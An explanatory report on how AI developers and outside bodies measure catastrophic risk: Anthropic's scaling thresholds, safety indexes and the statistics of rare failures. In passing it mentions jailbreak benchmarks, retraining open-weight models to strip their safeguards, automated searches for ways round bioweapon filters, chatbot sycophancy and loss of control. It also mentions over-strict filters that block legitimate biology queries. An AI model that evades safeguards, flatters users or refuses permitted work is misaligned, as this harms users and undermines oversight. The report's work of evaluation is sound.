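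In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, published a framework that sets a yellow line for each risk as an early warning and a red line to mark intolerable risk. Developers may release a model as usual if it is below the yellow line, must use stronger safeguards and control its release if it is between the lines, and must suspend development or release if it is above the red line. The laboratory tested recent models that month and found none above a red line or above the yellow line for cyberattacks. It could not rule out that most of them were above the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. Anthropic has had the same difficulty with its own biological thresholds.

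### Testing for novel biological weapons

Anthropic has two chemical and biological thresholds. It already treats its strongest models as having passed the first, CB-1, the one in the table. The second, CB-2, concerns new weapons whose consequences could match or exceed those of COVID-19. A model crosses CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it to design and deploy such a weapon without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise need.

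The policy's footnotes specify much of this. The team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs, the "small number" of specialists is in the hundreds, and "otherwise" means with only the best AI models of 2023. That baseline is fixed, so it does not rise with each new release. These details would help someone design a realistic test, but they leave open how good the team's plan has to be and how often the team has to succeed.

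*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results Anthropic published for its next model in November. Participants had 16 hours for a demanding research task on either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths. Thirteen of the 16 people on the first task and 14 of the 16 on the second thought they could not have finished in that time without Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with an earlier model, Opus 5.5. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited literature that was only superficially relevant and overestimated how new its ideas were.

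Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2. Mowshowitz agrees, but asks what higher number would have changed the decision. The work saved rose by almost 80% while feasibility stayed low, and readers cannot tell which result mattered more to the decision. The same question would arise if the next model saved 25 days and its best report scored 5. The participants also had significant trouble with the product and its tools, so the test may have understated what the model can do.

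Anthropic partly makes up for this uncertainty with precautions. It judged Mythos 5.1 to be below CB-2 only "with some uncertainty". *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the September card, attributes this judgment to the mistakes the model still made, which were hard to catch. Anthropic nevertheless kept the biological safeguards of the earlier Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, that model launched with almost all biology queries blocked. Safeguards this strict make the exact point at which a model crosses the threshold matter less, but they also hinder biologists with legitimate questions.

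Developers also need to measure their safeguards, including both their robustness to attack and their coverage, which is the share of all conversations they check. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in coverage that the company disclosed in August. The filters did not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. A test of how often attackers defeat the filters would have missed this gap.

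In September, a version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 without safeguards ran simulated influence campaigns and scored within the range associated with the company's "Tier 2" threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared to be saturated (too easy to distinguish between strong models) and used simulated people as targets. Both are real weaknesses, but the simulated targets were part of the test's design from the start, so a low score would have deserved just as much doubt.

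### Automated AI research, from policy to decision

The threshold for automated AI research has the clearest number in Anthropic's policy. The concern is that if AI speeds up AI development, all the other dangers could arrive very quickly. A developer meets the threshold if its models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if overall AI capabilities improve at double the normal rate and automation is plausibly a substantial cause.

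"Normal" means both the rate Anthropic would expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, computing power and efficiency each normally grow threefold in a year, for a combined factor of 9. At double the rate, the factor would be 9 × 9, or 81. Making researchers twice as productive would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

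**Replacing researchers.** Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assessed its models as of 15 July. Mowshowitz describes one of its tests, CoBench, in which a model has to find the root cause of problems that Anthropic has already solved internally. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, the later Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and Model 2, an unreleased internal model, scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%.

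This is an indicator with a stated level, which CB-2 lacks. The 62.8% score covers only problems that Mythos Preview could not reliably solve, so it doesn't measure the share of all research work that Model 2 can do. The test also covers diagnosing problems but not deciding which ones are worth working on, which researchers have to do as well. Model 2 had a much smaller lead on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. It was ahead by 1.5 points, or about a month's progress. Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work and did not give it a full set of general skills.

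To apply its threshold of doubling the rate of progress, Anthropic has to estimate both the speed of progress and its cause. *Overview*, a summary of the April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview, gives an acceleration of 1.86 to 4.3 times, depending on where the analyst places the bend in the trend. Most of that range is above 2, but Anthropic attributed the acceleration to advances by human researchers and therefore judged that the model had not crossed the threshold. That judgement requires staff to estimate how fast the same work would have gone without AI.

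METR, which had drafted the sample framework for the EU Code, then examined the question with access to private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Both can be true because Anthropic treats the doubling as an early warning, and most fears growth by a factor of a thousand to ten billion within a year.

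*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's separate estimate of the acceleration. Over 11 weeks, a small team studied performance data, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when it included other companies' models.

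These figures lie on both sides of the threshold. To illustrate with the policy's example, an acceleration of 1.1 would turn the yearly factor of 9 into about 11, and an acceleration of 2.9 would turn it into about 585. The crisis test described earlier required the upper end of the interval to be below the limit. Under that rule, Anthropic would have crossed its threshold, but under a rule that used the lower end, it would not have. The policy's threshold depends on whether the company observes or expects a doubling, but the policy does not specify how sure the company has to be.

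Anthropic decided on 10 November that it had met the threshold, as it stated in a securities filing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). The company based this on its "overall rate of progress" and on the models it expects to build, not on what its current models had shown. The system card for Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, concluded that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the card is about one model and the filing is about the company's direction. Mowshowitz disagrees with the card's conclusion, partly because METR had published its estimate only days before.

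A threshold that includes expectations lets a company act before the danger arrives, but it makes the decision harder to check, because two people can accept every test result and still disagree about next year's models. Outsiders also see less of the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove confidential information that could help competitors move faster, so nobody outside the company could recompute the result from what was published. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure, so better tests may not come soon.

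Once a model passes this threshold, the policy requires a delay only if Anthropic both lacks a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. Anthropic also plans to work on unusually ambitious security projects, keep central logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for problems, assess its models' alignment systematically, and improve its own attacks on its safeguards. It must obtain an outside review of any Risk Report that covers models past the threshold and contains significant redactions.

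One of these plans had a measurable goal. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records a promise from February to find ways around the company's chemical and biological filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. Anthropic built an automated system, compared its results with those of bounties held between April and September, and declared the goal met in October, almost three months early. The goal had a clear baseline and a deadline, but it measures how well Anthropic searches for weaknesses, and a better search does not by itself show that few remain.

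### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy required the company to have matching safeguards if a model passed a capability threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep risks below acceptable levels. Version 3.0 replaced this with two lists, one of what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do, and one of what it thinks the whole industry should do but does not promise to do alone.

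In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons, the first of which concerns measurement. Thresholds proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", and some models had clearly come close to one, but no one could establish whether they had crossed it. In biology, the models passed most of the tests that Anthropic could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were not strong evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more. The results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

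Anthropic had reported similar trouble before. Its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026) shows that an early version of the policy called for a sixfold "scaling buffer", a safety margin meant to give warning before a growing model became dangerous. By October 2024, the company had admitted that its tests in one area were not designed to establish this margin and that its methods could not predict it with confidence. Two weeks before the rewrite, it wrote that ruling out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached its research threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

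The other two reasons are that governments had moved slowly on AI safety and turned towards competitiveness and growth, and that one company alone might be unable to achieve the safeguards needed for more capable models. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which considers its own highest security level, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, "currently not possible". Anthropic also argues that if only careful companies stopped, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

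Critics reply that the company weakened a promise just as it was about to become hard to keep. Mowshowitz writes that the original idea was to agree in advance on what would follow if a given event occurred. He wants companies to honour thresholds even when they think a particular crossing should not count, because people in a hurry to release a model will find reasons to make an exception. He accepts that companies may sometimes loosen their rules, but wants a much higher bar for changing them, especially when a decision is pending. He now expects companies to alter or ignore any threshold that a model crosses in a way that seems harmless.

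The wording of these thresholds has kept changing. In April, Anthropic clarified that its research threshold refers to the pace of AI progress, not researchers' productivity. In May, it revised its threshold for novel biological weapons. Mowshowitz worries that the new version covers only the replacement of scarce experts and could miss other routes to such a weapon. Clearer definitions make thresholds easier to measure, but frequent revisions make it harder to compare results from one model to the next.

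Anthropic's defence of loosening its commitments is strongest on security. If it promised a level of protection that nobody can reach, it would either be the only company to stop or define that level loosely enough to meet it. The ambiguity of the tests is a weaker reason for softening the consequences, because a developer that cannot tell whether a model has crossed a threshold can act as though it has. Anthropic did this when it introduced stronger biological safeguards in May 2025. Uncertainty in the tests is therefore at least as good a reason for a wider safety margin as for a looser commitment.

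The public gets more information in return for the lost commitment. Anthropic now has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and acknowledge significant risks even where competitors' models pose them too. If the industry's overall risk is high and Anthropic's decision to continue depends heavily on comparison with competitors, its board and an oversight trust have to approve the report. Mowshowitz was sceptical of the reports at first but now thinks he was wrong, because Anthropic disclosed alarming facts it could have withheld.

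The reports still don't define the main quantity, the level of risk. In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" and revised its February rating in the same way. Mowshowitz finds no strict definition of these levels and would be inclined to choose "medium". Without a probability or scenario for each level, neither he nor Anthropic can show that the other is wrong.

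### SaferAI's assessment of twelve developers

Anthropic's problems are common across the industry. In December 2025 the research organisation SaferAI published an assessment that scored twelve developers' safety frameworks on 65 criteria, covering how they identify risks, analyse and evaluate them, treat them, and govern the process. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A developer that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, which means that much of what SaferAI asks for was not in any framework.

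Missing numbers were among the most widespread gaps. Developers generally did not state a quantitative risk tolerance or the capability level at which they would pause development. Without a stated risk tolerance, a developer cannot show that its risk and control thresholds together keep harm to an acceptable level. It can still choose a precise score, such as Anthropic's 85% on CoBench, but it cannot derive that score from a stated amount of harm.

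The scores apply to written policies, so a framework could describe excellent filters and lose no points when those filters fail to run on 133 million conversations. SaferAI also scores frameworks against its own standard. Campos and Papadatos, who proposed the method of paired thresholds, work there. A developer that controls risk well in some other way could score badly. The method has good precedents in aviation and nuclear power, but they do not show that the highest-scoring frameworks prevent the most harm.

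An overall percentage also depends on how much each area counts. Suppose one developer scores 70% for governance and 10% for thresholds, while another scores 30% and 40%. If both areas count equally, the first developer leads by 40% to 35%. If thresholds count three times as much, the second leads by 37.5% to 25%. A regulator deciding whether a model may be released would probably care more about thresholds, while an investor comparing how companies are run might prefer equal weights.

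Some of Anthropic's changes since the assessment would raise its score, and others would lower it. It now publishes regular Risk Reports and has let METR examine private evidence, but it no longer makes safeguards an unconditional requirement for training and releasing a dangerous model. Whether the new policy deserves a higher score depends on how much an assessor values disclosure compared with a binding limit.

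## What do public risk monitors and safety indexes measure?

SaferAI's percentages compare what developers have put in writing. A hospital choosing a chatbot, or a regulator deciding which company to inspect first, also needs to know how the models behave and what the companies do. Three public systems supply some of this information. One scores models on dangerous abilities and safeguards, another grades chatbots' answers to hazardous requests, and the third grades companies' practices.

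### Concordia AI's risk monitor

Concordia AI launched the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform in 2025, according to its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. The platform covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of human control over a model. Its first report included models from 15 developers, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek.

The testers use two kinds of benchmark. Capability benchmarks measure dangerous knowledge and skill. WMDP-Cyber tests knowledge of cyberattacks, Cybench consists of hacking puzzles, and BioLP-Bench tests whether a model can identify what is wrong with a laboratory procedure. Safety benchmarks measure how a model handles dangerous requests and how honest it is. SOSBench counts how many harmful scientific questions a model refuses, StrongReject tests a model's safeguards against 31 methods of getting around them, and MASK measures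 honesty. The testers use these results to give each model a capability score and a safety score.

The platform combines the two scores into a Risk Index, which is higher for models that are more capable and less safe. A simplified formula, which is not the platform's own, shows how an index of this kind behaves:

illustrative index = capability score × (100 − safety score) / 100

Suppose a strong model scores 80 for capability and 95 for safety, and a weak one scores 40 and 70. The strong model's index is 4 and the weak model's is 12, so the weak model looks three times as risky. If the strong model's safety score falls from 95 to 85, its index triples to 12, although its capability hasn't changed. If the strong model has open weights and somebody retrains it to ignore its safeguards, the safety score no longer applies and the index could go as high as 80.

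A Risk Index does not measure the probability and severity of harm. Capability and safety scores don't include the number of attackers or the damage per attack, so an index twice as high does not mean twice the expected harm.

In the first report, the highest Risk Index of any model had risen over the previous year by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. Capabilities had grown quickly; the best score on WMDP-Cyber, for example, rose from 68.9 to 88.0. Safeguards varied widely: on SOSBench's biology questions, only 15% of models refused more than 80% of the harmful requests, and 35% refused fewer than 20%. The GPT and Claude families had consistently low indices in all four areas. Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, were far more capable than other models but about as safe.

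In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. An average of the two would have hidden this difference. In August, a few weeks after launching version 2.0 of the platform, it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. A jump like this may not reflect the models alone, because a new version may bring new benchmarks or a new formula.

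The platform tests models that are already public, so it cannot prevent their release. It can help a government choose which models to examine, or give a developer a reason to strengthen its safeguards before publishing the weights of its next model. An assessment of a single model is better suited to a release decision. DeepSeek commissioned one from the same organisation, Concordia AI, which published it in November as *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). The evaluators designed, ran and interpreted the tests. DeepSeek did not review or veto the findings, and the two sides agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the results.

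### AILuminate's safety grades

AILuminate has a narrower scope and rates the answers of a general-purpose chatbot. MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops benchmarks, released the first version in December 2024. *AILuminate*, the paper that introduced it, lists 12 categories of hazard: violent crime, nonviolent crime, sexual crime, child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons, suicide and self-harm, hate, sexual content, defamation, privacy violations, intellectual property violations, and specialised advice on elections, finance, health or law.

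To grade a chatbot on AILuminate, MLCommons' safety benchmark, testers send it more than 24,000 prompts. According to KMWorld's *MLCommons introduces AILuminate an important benchmark to measure the safety of LLMs*, the developers of the first models tested had no advance access to the prompts or to the software that judged the answers, which made it harder to train a model for the test. That software combines several openly available safety models, which MLCommons adjusted for this task. It flags answers that violate a written standard, and the percentage of answers flagged determines the grade.

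Most of the grades compare a system with a "reference model", which MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* describes as a composite of the two best-performing open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. The last column of the table assumes, for illustration, that the reference model violates the standard in 2% of its answers.

| Grade | Rule | Violations, if the reference model has 2% |
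|---|---|---|
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference model's violations | Above 6% |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times | Above 3%, up to 6% |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times | 1% to 3% |
| Very Good | Less than 0.5 times | Below 1% |
| Excellent | Fewer than 0.1% of answers | Below 0.1% |

Only "Excellent" has a fixed limit, and the other grades depend on a reference model. If a better reference model with 1% violations replaced the old one, an unchanged chatbot with 2.5% would drop from "Good" to "Fair". Updating the reference is a useful way to raise the standard as the industry improves, but it means that buyers should compare grades only within one version of the benchmark. "Good" also means competitive with other chatbots, so a chatbot with that grade would still be too dangerous for a children's hospital if all the others were.

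As in the crisis test, false alarms could far outnumber bad answers. A chatbot rated excellent may give at most 23 bad answers to 24,000 prompts, but software that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless answers would produce about 240 false alarms.

MLCommons publishes a grade for each hazard and an overall grade, and the separate grades can matter more. If the prompts were divided equally, with 2,000 in each category, a chatbot that gave 200 bad answers would have an overall rate of 0.8%, which is Very Good in the table. But if all 200 concerned suicide and self-harm, it would fail 10% of the prompts in that category, which would be Poor against the same 2% reference.

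AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024) reports other limits of the benchmark's first version. That version covered only English text and single exchanges, so a chatbot that responds safely to a first message but unsafely after an hour of conversation could still get a high grade. MLCommons left out hazards that need a longer context, such as bias. The benchmark would therefore have been a poor test for much of GPT-4o's sycophancy, even though it includes self-harm.

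Within those limits, AILuminate is more useful than the other two systems for deciding whether to release a chatbot. Developers can ask MLCommons to test their systems. A company could release a chatbot only if it is graded Good or better on every hazard, and a buyer could require the same grades in a contract. However, the 12 hazard categories do not cover help with sophisticated cyberattacks or models that evade control.

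### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains:

- Risk assessment (6 indicators) includes tests of dangerous capabilities, studies of how much a model helps people do harm, and testing by outsiders before release.
- Current harms (9) includes four sets of safety benchmark results, privacy, serious incidents and military use.
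- Safety frameworks (4) follows the structure that SaferAI developed for *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).
- Existential safety (4) concerns plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.
- Governance and accountability (4) covers company structure and protection for whistleblowers.
- Information sharing (10) ranges from publishing system prompts to positions on AI legislation.

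The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June from company documents, research, news reports and benchmark results. They also sent each company a survey. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer it. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Sharon Li and the governance researcher Robert Trager, then read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade for each domain in their own field. They used written standards but decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for A+ to 0 for F, averaged the experts' grades within each domain, and then averaged the six domain scores.

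| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
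| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The index mostly rates companies' practices, which don't always match how their models behave. Alibaba Cloud got an F for risk assessment, yet the experts found its benchmark performance stronger than expected. A company can have a fairly well-behaved model without having done the tests that would justify confidence in it.

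The institute keeps the individual grades confidential and reports no measure of agreement between the experts, so readers can't tell whether a domain average of C means that everyone chose C or that half chose A and half chose F. The experts disagreed in some areas, including governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Some found little to evaluate there, while others gave weight to the fact that no retaliation against whistleblowers had been reported.

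Small differences in the overall scores mean very little. If all seven experts had graded a domain, one of them could have raised OpenAI's overall score by about 0.02 by grading it a full letter higher in that domain. That is roughly the difference between its 2.28 and the 2.3 needed for a C+. The report gives OpenAI a C in its table of results and a C+ in the text. The gap of 0.01 between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud is even less informative, but the gap between Anthropic and Mistral is far too large for one expert to have caused.

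The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies tell it, and that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor practice. A developer that runs excellent tests in secret would get a low grade. Chinese companies could be at a particular disadvantage because they tend to follow government standards more than voluntary commitments. The experts therefore received a summary of Chinese regulation for each domain.

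The index's grades can't justify releasing or withholding a particular model, because the evidence covers the company as a whole and goes out of date. DeepSeek's F for risk assessment, for example, predates the assessment DeepSeek commissioned from Concordia AI. The grades are more useful to a regulator choosing whom to inspect or a customer choosing a supplier. Developers can also use the experts' criticisms as a to-do list before the next release. None of the nine companies had run a controlled study of how much its flagship model helps people cause harm, and almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing finished only after a period of broad use inside the company.

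### How a composite index is made

A composite index is a single number that combines several measurements. The standard guide to building one is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Its steps include selecting the measurements, putting them on a common scale, weighting them and combining them. A different choice at any of these steps can change the ranking.

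The choice of tests determines what an index can measure and affects how much each topic counts. If an index includes three tests of refusal and one of honesty, and weights them equally, refusal makes up three quarters of the result. Test names don't reliably show such overlaps, because Desai and colleagues found that safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked models differently. Some safety scores also partly reflect a model's general ability.

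Scaling is necessary because a refusal rate and a count of incidents have different units. A common method sets the worst result to 0 and the best to 100:

scaled score = 100 × (result − worst) / (best − worst)

Suppose three models refuse 96%, 98% and 99% of harmful requests. If the results are scaled so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 100, the models score 0, 67 and 100, which makes a three-point difference look large. If a fourth model that refuses 60% is added, the first model's score rises from 0 to 92, although its behaviour has not changed.

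Weights express how much each measurement matters. Leaving them out gives every measurement equal weight. For example, *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), describes a CAIS dashboard whose risk ranking uses the average score on six tests of high-risk behaviour.

Changing the weights can reverse a ranking of models, just as it can reverse a ranking of companies' frameworks. In an invented example, two models each have scores from 0 to 100, where higher is better, for misuse safety (how well the model resists people with bad intentions) and controllability (how reliably people can correct or stop it).

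| | Model A | Model B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse safety | 90 | 65 | A is better |
| Controllability | 40 | 60 | B is better |
| Average with equal weights | 65 | 62.5 | A leads |
| Average with 40% for misuse safety and 60% for controllability | 60 | 62 | B leads |
| Floor of 50 on each score | Fails | Passes | A is rejected |

First place changes when misuse safety counts for about 44% of the total. More careful testing of the models can't determine the right percentage, because it depends on which harm people want to avoid more. The handbook advises index makers to recalculate their results under other reasonable choices, which here would show how easily the ranking changes.

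The result also depends on how the scores are combined. In an ordinary average with equal weights, a point gained on misuse safety makes up for a point lost on controllability. A geometric mean, the square root of the two scores multiplied together, penalises uneven scores. It gives A 60 and B about 62.4, so B leads even with equal weights. With a floor, a high score on one measure cannot make up for a score below the limit on the other, so a model with 100 for misuse safety and 49 for controllability would still fail.

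Concordia AI's first report also compared models without weighting safety against capability. It identified the models for which no other model was both more capable and less safe, and most of them were reasoning models. This comparison points to the models that deserve attention first, but it often leaves several models unranked against each other.

### Arguments for and against indexes

The best argument for indexes is that hardly anyone has time to read the safety documents of nine companies, which report different tests in different formats. An outside body can apply one procedure to all nine companies and repeat it to reveal trends, such as the stagnation in loss-of-control safety, that a single system card would not show.

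Indexes may also put pressure on companies, since a company might well improve its practices to avoid a public failing grade. Meta rose from sixth to fourth place and xAI fell from fourth to seventh between the 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, which covered eight companies, and the 2026 edition. But the 2026 edition says that several companies updated their safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the EU and the United States, so the laws may have had more influence than the index. The 2026 edition also had two new indicators and a new expert, which could explain some of the changes in rank.

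Critics can point to value judgements in the choice of the 37 indicators. One records whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe, and a person who opposes such a ban could reasonably object to that indicator. Another records whether the company answered the institute's own survey. Axios notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk. The outside panel limits the institute's influence on the grades, but the institute still selects the indicators and the panel.

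The equal weighting of domains is another such judgement. Each domain counts for a sixth of the overall grade, whether it has four indicators or ten, so an indicator in existential safety contributes about 4% of the total on average, and one in information sharing less than 2%. This may be the right balance, but a reader who sees only "C+" would not know that the grade depends on this choice of weights.

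Safety indexes can agree because they share evidence. The Future of Life Institute uses CAIS's benchmark results and SaferAI's indicators, so a company that scores badly with all three has not necessarily failed three independent checks.

The most serious objection to basing release decisions on an overall grade is that a high score in one domain can hide a dangerously low score in another. Anthropic's overall C+ includes a B+ for information sharing and a D+ for existential safety, and publishing a system prompt, which is a form of information sharing, does not help keep a model under control. If companies had needed at least a C in every domain, all nine would have failed, because none scored above D+ for existential safety.

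Index makers can answer part of this objection by publishing the separate scores beside the total, as the institute does. A developer deciding on a release should ignore the total and set a minimum score for each serious hazard. Choosing that minimum is also a value judgement, and the 50 in the example would need to be based on a risk tolerance and a risk model. But the developer would at least have to defend a specific limit for controllability, which it can avoid by relying on an average.

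## How much testing can support a claim about rare failures?

A minimum score for each serious hazard is useful only if the developer can test whether a model meets it. A few hundred test conversations are enough to find a fault that occurs in 5% of conversations, but not one that occurs in one in a million.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails in a share p of conversations, and the result of each test conversation is independent of the others. Each conversation goes well with probability 1 − p, so all n of them go well with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. An evaluator who has seen no failures can work out how high p would have to be for such a clean result to have only a 5% chance:

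(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3 / n

If a system has no failures in n independent tests, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. This is a limit, not an estimate, so the true rate could be far lower or even zero.

| Clean trials | Upper limit on the failure rate | Daily failures at that limit, with 100 million conversations a day |
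|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 1 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 300 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 10 |

A model that passes 10,000 tests without a failure could still fail 30,000 times a day in use. To show that the failure rate is below one in 10 million, a developer needs about 30 million trials without a failure. If a short chat cost one cent to run and grade, testing each new version of the model would cost $300,000. If each run were an agent's task that cost $10, it would cost $300 million.

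Requiring zero failures also rejects many models that meet the limit. A model that fails once in 30 million conversations has a third of the allowed failure rate of one in 10 million, yet it has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 30 million trials. The developer could decide before testing to allow one failure, but would then need about 47 million trials for the same confidence. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to choose the number of test items with a power analysis where possible. A power analysis calculates, before the test, how likely the test is to detect a difference that matters.

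### Related test cases

Developers can produce thousands of test prompts by filling in templates, for example by changing the name, age and city in one story about a user in crisis. A model that handles one version well will probably handle the others well too, so each extra version adds less information than the first. Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

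Here m is the number of prompts per template, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between results from the same template. ρ is 0 if those results are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. Dividing the total number of prompts by the design effect gives the number of independent prompts that would be equally informative.

With 100 templates of 100 prompts each and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.1, or 10.9, so the 10,000 prompts are equivalent to about 917 independent ones. If the model passes them all, the upper limit on its failure rate is roughly 1 in 300 instead of 1 in 3,300, and 100 million conversations a day could include about 330,000 failures. This adjustment is only approximate when failures are very rare. Adding prompts to the same templates hardly helps, because even a million would be equivalent to fewer than 1,000 independent prompts. Spreading 10,000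 prompts over 1,000 templates would make them equivalent to about 5,300.

The same problem arises when evaluators repeat prompts. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) collected 9,000 answers per model from 90 prompts, and predicted the number of failures in use by multiplying the failure rate by the expected number of queries. If the correlation between answers to the same prompt were again 0.1, the 9,000 answers would be worth about 830 independent ones. The prediction also assumes that the 90 prompts are typical of what users ask.

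*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) tested models on questions with interchangeable details and found that failures were concentrated at a few values of some numbers, while names, drinks and places made little difference. Evaluators would therefore learn more by varying the numbers than by varying the names.

NIST's *New Report* introduces AI 800-3, a February 2026 publication on statistical methods for separating these sources of variation. AI 800-3 distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider set of similar questions. Safety claims are nearly always about the wider set. Estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain because the evaluator could have drawn different questions, so a difference between two models may be statistically significant on the benchmark but not on the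 wider set.

To estimate generalized accuracy, NIST analysed 22 AI models on three benchmarks with generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each question's difficulty and each AI model's ability. This method gave narrower intervals than simple averages but required more assumptions. It also separated the variation between questions from the variation when an AI model answered the same question again. On two tasks, reading simple tables and identifying logical fallacies, a set of AI models averaged about 83%. They answered individual table questions more consistently than individual fallacy questions, but their results varied more between table questions than between fallacy questions. An evaluator with money for more tests should therefore probably write new table questions rather than repeat the old ones.

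These methods help little when a test produces no failures. Every result is then the same, so evaluators have to estimate the correlation from earlier models or other tests.

### Grader errors

Large tests usually depend on automated graders, whose false alarms can outnumber the real failures, as in the crisis example. Suppose that a model fails in 0.1% of conversations, and that the grader catches 90% of failures but wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations:

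measured rate = 90% × 0.1% + 1% × 99.9% ≈ 1.1%

The measured rate is about 11 times the true rate, and only 8% of the flagged conversations are real failures. An evaluator who knows both of the grader's error rates can correct the result:

true rate = (measured rate − false alarm rate) / (share of failures caught − false alarm rate)

With the unrounded measured rate of 1.089%, this is 0.089% divided by 89%, or 0.1%.

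The correction is very sensitive to the false alarm rate. If that rate is 1% but the evaluator assumes 0.9%, the formula gives a failure rate of 0.21%, about twice the true rate. If the evaluator assumes 1.1%, the formula gives a negative failure rate, which is impossible. To estimate a false alarm rate of 1% to within 0.1 percentage points, people would have to label about 38,000 harmless conversations, which may be more than the test itself contains. The grader may also perform differently on a new model, whose failures may not resemble the ones used to check the grader.

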